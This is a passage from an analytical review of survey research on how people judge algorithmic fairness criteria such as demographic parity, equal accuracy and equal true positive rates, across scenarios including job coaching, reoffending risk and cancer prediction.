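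Then 54 of the students chose which of four criteria they considered most appropriate. The other 55 answered two guiding questions, about who benefits from coaching and whether everybody deserves it equally, and their answers determined the criterion. The numbers below are calculated from the counts in the paper.

| What to compare between the groups | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
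| Accuracy | 19 | 6 |
| Selection rates | 14 | 8 |
| True positive rates | 17 | 31 |
| Share of the whole group who get coaching and then a job | 4 | 10 |

About a quarter of the unguided students chose equal selection rates, far fewer than the 73 to 80 percent of participants whom Srivastava and colleagues matched to demographic parity. Base rates may partly explain the difference, but the students also chose from an explicit list of criteria after reading the definitions.

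The results from Kandul and colleagues don't show that the guidance helped people make more informed choices, although the researchers think it did. Three of the six possible combinations of answers led to true positive rates, so half of the people answering at random would have ended up there. The actual figure was 56 percent, and the researchers could not distinguish the guided choices from random ones in their own test.

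After calculating their chosen measure, the students also rated the fairness of the agency's decisions, with everyone rating the same set. Those who had compared accuracy, which differed by 5 points, gave an average rating of 4.2 out of 7, while those who had compared selection rates, which differed by 21 points, gave an average of 3.0.

Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, found that learning about group differences can reverse a preference for equality. They asked 85 people, most with some technical background, to rate hypothetical cancer-prediction models. Participants preferred a model that was equally accurate for both races when they knew that models trained on each race alone had performed equally well, or knew nothing about how those models had performed. When the separate models differed by ten points, participants gave the highest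 ratings to a combined model that kept the difference.

They even tended to rate it above a model that raised accuracy for the worse-served race to the level of the other, although the evidence for that was weaker. This is strange, because nobody would lose from such an improvement. Some participants may have thought the improvement unrealistic. The study also concerns equal accuracy, so it is only indirect evidence about selection rates.

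Tong and colleagues left out base rates because they expected them to confuse people. Anyone surveying the public about demographic parity has the same difficulty, since people can't judge how parity affects errors without understanding base rates.

### Benefits, burdens and other surveys

Parity did best in the reoffending scenario, where a positive prediction is a burden, and worst in hiring and job coaching, where it is a benefit. The cancer scenario falls in between, because a high-risk rating can lead to needless treatment for a healthy person but save a sick person's life. This pattern is consistent with people wanting burdens shared equally and benefits given on merit, but does not establish it.

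Other surveys don't fit that pattern well. Kandul and colleagues cite a bail study by Harrison and others in which a slim majority preferred equal false positive rates to equal accuracy or equal selection rates. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) reports that people judging predictions of child maltreatment preferred equalised odds. Both predictions burden the person flagged, and neither study found that people most favoured equal selection rates.

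Experiments that use the same method for a benefit and a burden would be a better test. In *Is It Fair to be Accurate?*, Vancompernolle Vromman, Hericher and colleagues (2026) studied both hiring and dismissal, and found that approval of a company's fairer algorithm depended on how much less accurate it was. But they compared an accurate, gender-biased algorithm with a less accurate, unbiased one, so their results show how people react to bias, not whether people regard unequal selection rates as bias.

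People may also care about parity more for some characteristics than for others. In *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models* (2025), participants assessed a tool that predicts surgeons' decisions. For race, parity (equal predictions regardless of the surgeon's decision) had a weight of 0.14 in their judgements, compared with 0.44 and 0.42 for two criteria that take the decision into account. For gender, the weights were much closer, at 0.29, 0.31 and 0.40.

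Participants in *I think this is fair* (2025) could choose from eight fairness measures or design their own. They most often chose counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person would have received the same decision if they had belonged to another group. According to the paper, AI experts often use demographic parity instead because it is easy to implement and common in legal compliance, so their use of it is weak evidence that they consider it the fairest criterion.

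### What an endorsement can show

A survey can show which of the available options people choose, given a particular description. Srivastava and colleagues go further and argue that the most appropriate definition of fairness is the one that reflects people's idea of it in the context. *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) objects that this kind of research assumes people are good judges of fairness. The objection seems right. A majority can support an unjust rule, particularly if it harms a minority, and Mourali and colleagues' results show that the majority view would depend on which party's supporters answered. Public opinion still matters to a court or a bank that wants people to accept its decisions, but it doesn't determine whether those decisions are fair.

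A survey could test whether people would still endorse parity if they knew its effect on errors. For COMPAS, researchers could show participants the corrected base rates of 43 percent for black defendants and 30 percent for white defendants, explain that these count arrests and not crimes, and ask them to choose between tools that differ in selection rates and number of mistakes. None of the surveys here did this.

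*Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, by Hsiao, Roth and colleagues, describes a tool that lets participants set the risk cut-offs themselves and watch how the competing fairness measures change. The researchers also plan to use it to study whether the way they ask the question changes what people call fair.
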